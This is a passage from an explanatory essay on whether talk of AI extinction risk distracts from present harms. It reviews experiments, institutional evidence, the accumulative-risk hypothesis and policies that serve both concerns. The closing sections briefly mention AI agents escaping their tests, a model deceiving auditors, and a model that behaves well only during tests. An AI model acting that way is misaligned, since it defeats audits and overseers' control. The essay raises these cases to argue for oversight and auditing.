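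The history is a reason to ask whose idea of a good future AI companies are pursuing. It is very weak evidence about whether a superintelligence would escape control, because an idea's origin does not determine whether it is true. Many people who worry about extinction belong to none of the seven movements. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan asks whether the label explains anything. One problem is that it groups people who want to build superintelligence quickly with people who want to ban it.

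Gebru and Torres's recommendation is less controversial than their diagnosis. They want researchers to work on defined tasks for which they can develop safety protocols, rather than on systems meant to do everything. MIRI's draft treaty would similarly permit narrow AI and halt the development of more general systems. Someone who thinks the fear of extinction is nonsense could therefore still support much of the same policy.

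### An experiment on distraction

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

Three groups of participants each read five headlines with short introductions, one group about existential risks, another about immediate harms and the third about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

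The table shows how the answers of people who read about existential risk differed from those of the control group. An asterisk marks results that were not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

| What people rated | Earlier experiment | June experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28 (February) | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12* |
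| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | +0.36* (May) | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | −0.42* (May) | +0.11* |

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses. With a 5 percent chance of a false positive on each, about three would look significant even if the headlines had no effect.

The fall of 0.42 is the only result here that supports the distraction claim, and it narrowly missed statistical significance (corrected *p* = 0.051, against the usual cut-off of 0.05). The larger June experiment found a small rise, and a simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.16 on a ten-point scale. Participants also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read. These results are fairly good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs.

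But participants could give every danger a high score, whereas governments have to divide a limited budget among them. A legislator who spends a month on a superintelligence bill has a month less for facial recognition, even if she is still just as concerned about it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point, that the experiments are evidence against the idea that individuals get distracted, but don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas make documented harms less visible.

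Some of Hoes and Gilardi's other measures would come closer to testing this. They asked some participants to rank the risks, which forces a choice, and to support a petition on responsible AI, but the main text of their article does not report those results. The experiments also measured the effect of reading five headlines once, not of several years of news coverage.

### Whether institutions get distracted

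Swoboda and colleagues examine the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from real harms today. In their reconstruction, such talk distracts because it increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies steer the discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI. For each supposed effect, they ask whether it happens, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

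Funding for generative AI did grow almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation than fear of extinction. Executives do dominate many policy debates, but tobacco and energy executives did too, and they usually played down the dangers. Frightening the public would also be a risky way to avoid regulation, as the Sanders–Casar bill, with its prison terms, suggests.

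California's governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed the bill on catastrophic risks. President Biden's 2023 executive order covered bias, fraud and job losses as well as the largest models. Swoboda and colleagues also cite evidence that public interest in AI ethics held steady or grew while worry about extinction rose, and that AI ethics organisations kept their funding.

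They conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, although they accept that some distraction is possible. That seems right on the evidence they give, but this evidence is mostly a set of examples. Interest in AI ethics has held steady, but it might have grown faster without the talk of extinction. One author, Risto Uuk, also works for the Future of Life Institute, which has taken a side in this debate. A better test would track grants, staff and legislative time over several years, and compare places where extinction became a political issue with places where it did not.

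### Present harms that add up

The two sides may also be wrong to treat their concerns as separate. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that harms from existing AI could make other existential risks worse, even if nobody ever built an unaligned AGI. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) develops this idea into an alternative to the usual "decisive" hypothesis, in which a superintelligence causes a sudden catastrophe. Under the "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society until a shock causes an irreversible collapse.

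Her example is set in 2040. Forged videos and personalised propaganda have made it hard to know what is true. Household devices are easy to hack, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments that no longer trust each other cannot organise a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. None of the earlier problems could have ended civilisation alone, but together they left it unable to recover.

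A small calculation with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance each year of a major shock, such as a continent-wide blackout. If healthy institutions fail to recover from one shock in a thousand, the risk of permanent collapse over 50 years is

1 − (1 − 0.05 × 0.001)^50 ≈ 0.25 percent.

If distrust and unemployment raise the failure rate to one in fifty, the risk rises to about 4.9 percent, even though shocks are no more frequent. The result depends almost entirely on the failure rate, which nobody knows how to measure. Kasirzadeh accepts that researchers still need ways to tell when accumulated damage is becoming critical.

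She also considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, so a failure in one region can spread everywhere, as Covid-19 did. But Covid-19 only partly supports her reply, because the world recovered from it. Some people would probably survive even the wars in her scenario, and their descendants might rebuild. The accumulative hypothesis is therefore a better argument for a risk of permanent collapse than for a risk of extinction.

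Accumulated harms could still make a takeover more likely. Governments that cannot tell real evidence from forgeries would find it harder to agree that an AI agent had escaped, or to trust each other's inspectors.

### Policies that help with both

Kasirzadeh recommends two layers of oversight. A central authority would monitor the most advanced systems, while regulators in each sector would track smaller harms and share what they found, much as financial regulators look for threats to the whole banking system. Many individual measures would also help with both present harms and the risk of extinction.

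| Measure | Effect on present harms | Effect on loss of control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reporting of incidents | Regulators learn which products hurt people | Regulators learn when agents escape their tests |
| Outside audits | Auditors can find bias and errors | Auditors can find deception and dangerous abilities |
| Whistleblower protection | Staff can reveal concealed harms | Staff can reveal unsafe training |
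| Secure hospitals and power grids | Criminals do less damage | An escaped system does less damage |
| Removing bias from training data | Direct benefit | Little effect |
| Compute thresholds | Little effect, since much harmful software is small | Covers the largest training runs |

In the last two rows, the two sides have to compete for money and political attention. Some critics would end this competition by dropping separate work on takeovers. They argue that every danger from AI comes from careless or malicious people, so guarding against those people is enough. Swoboda and colleagues answer that one can describe any technological disaster as a human failing, but doing so doesn't identify which failings to prevent. Identifying them may require studying takeover scenarios. For example, an auditor who can find a biased hiring tool will not necessarily catch a model that behaves well only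 during tests.
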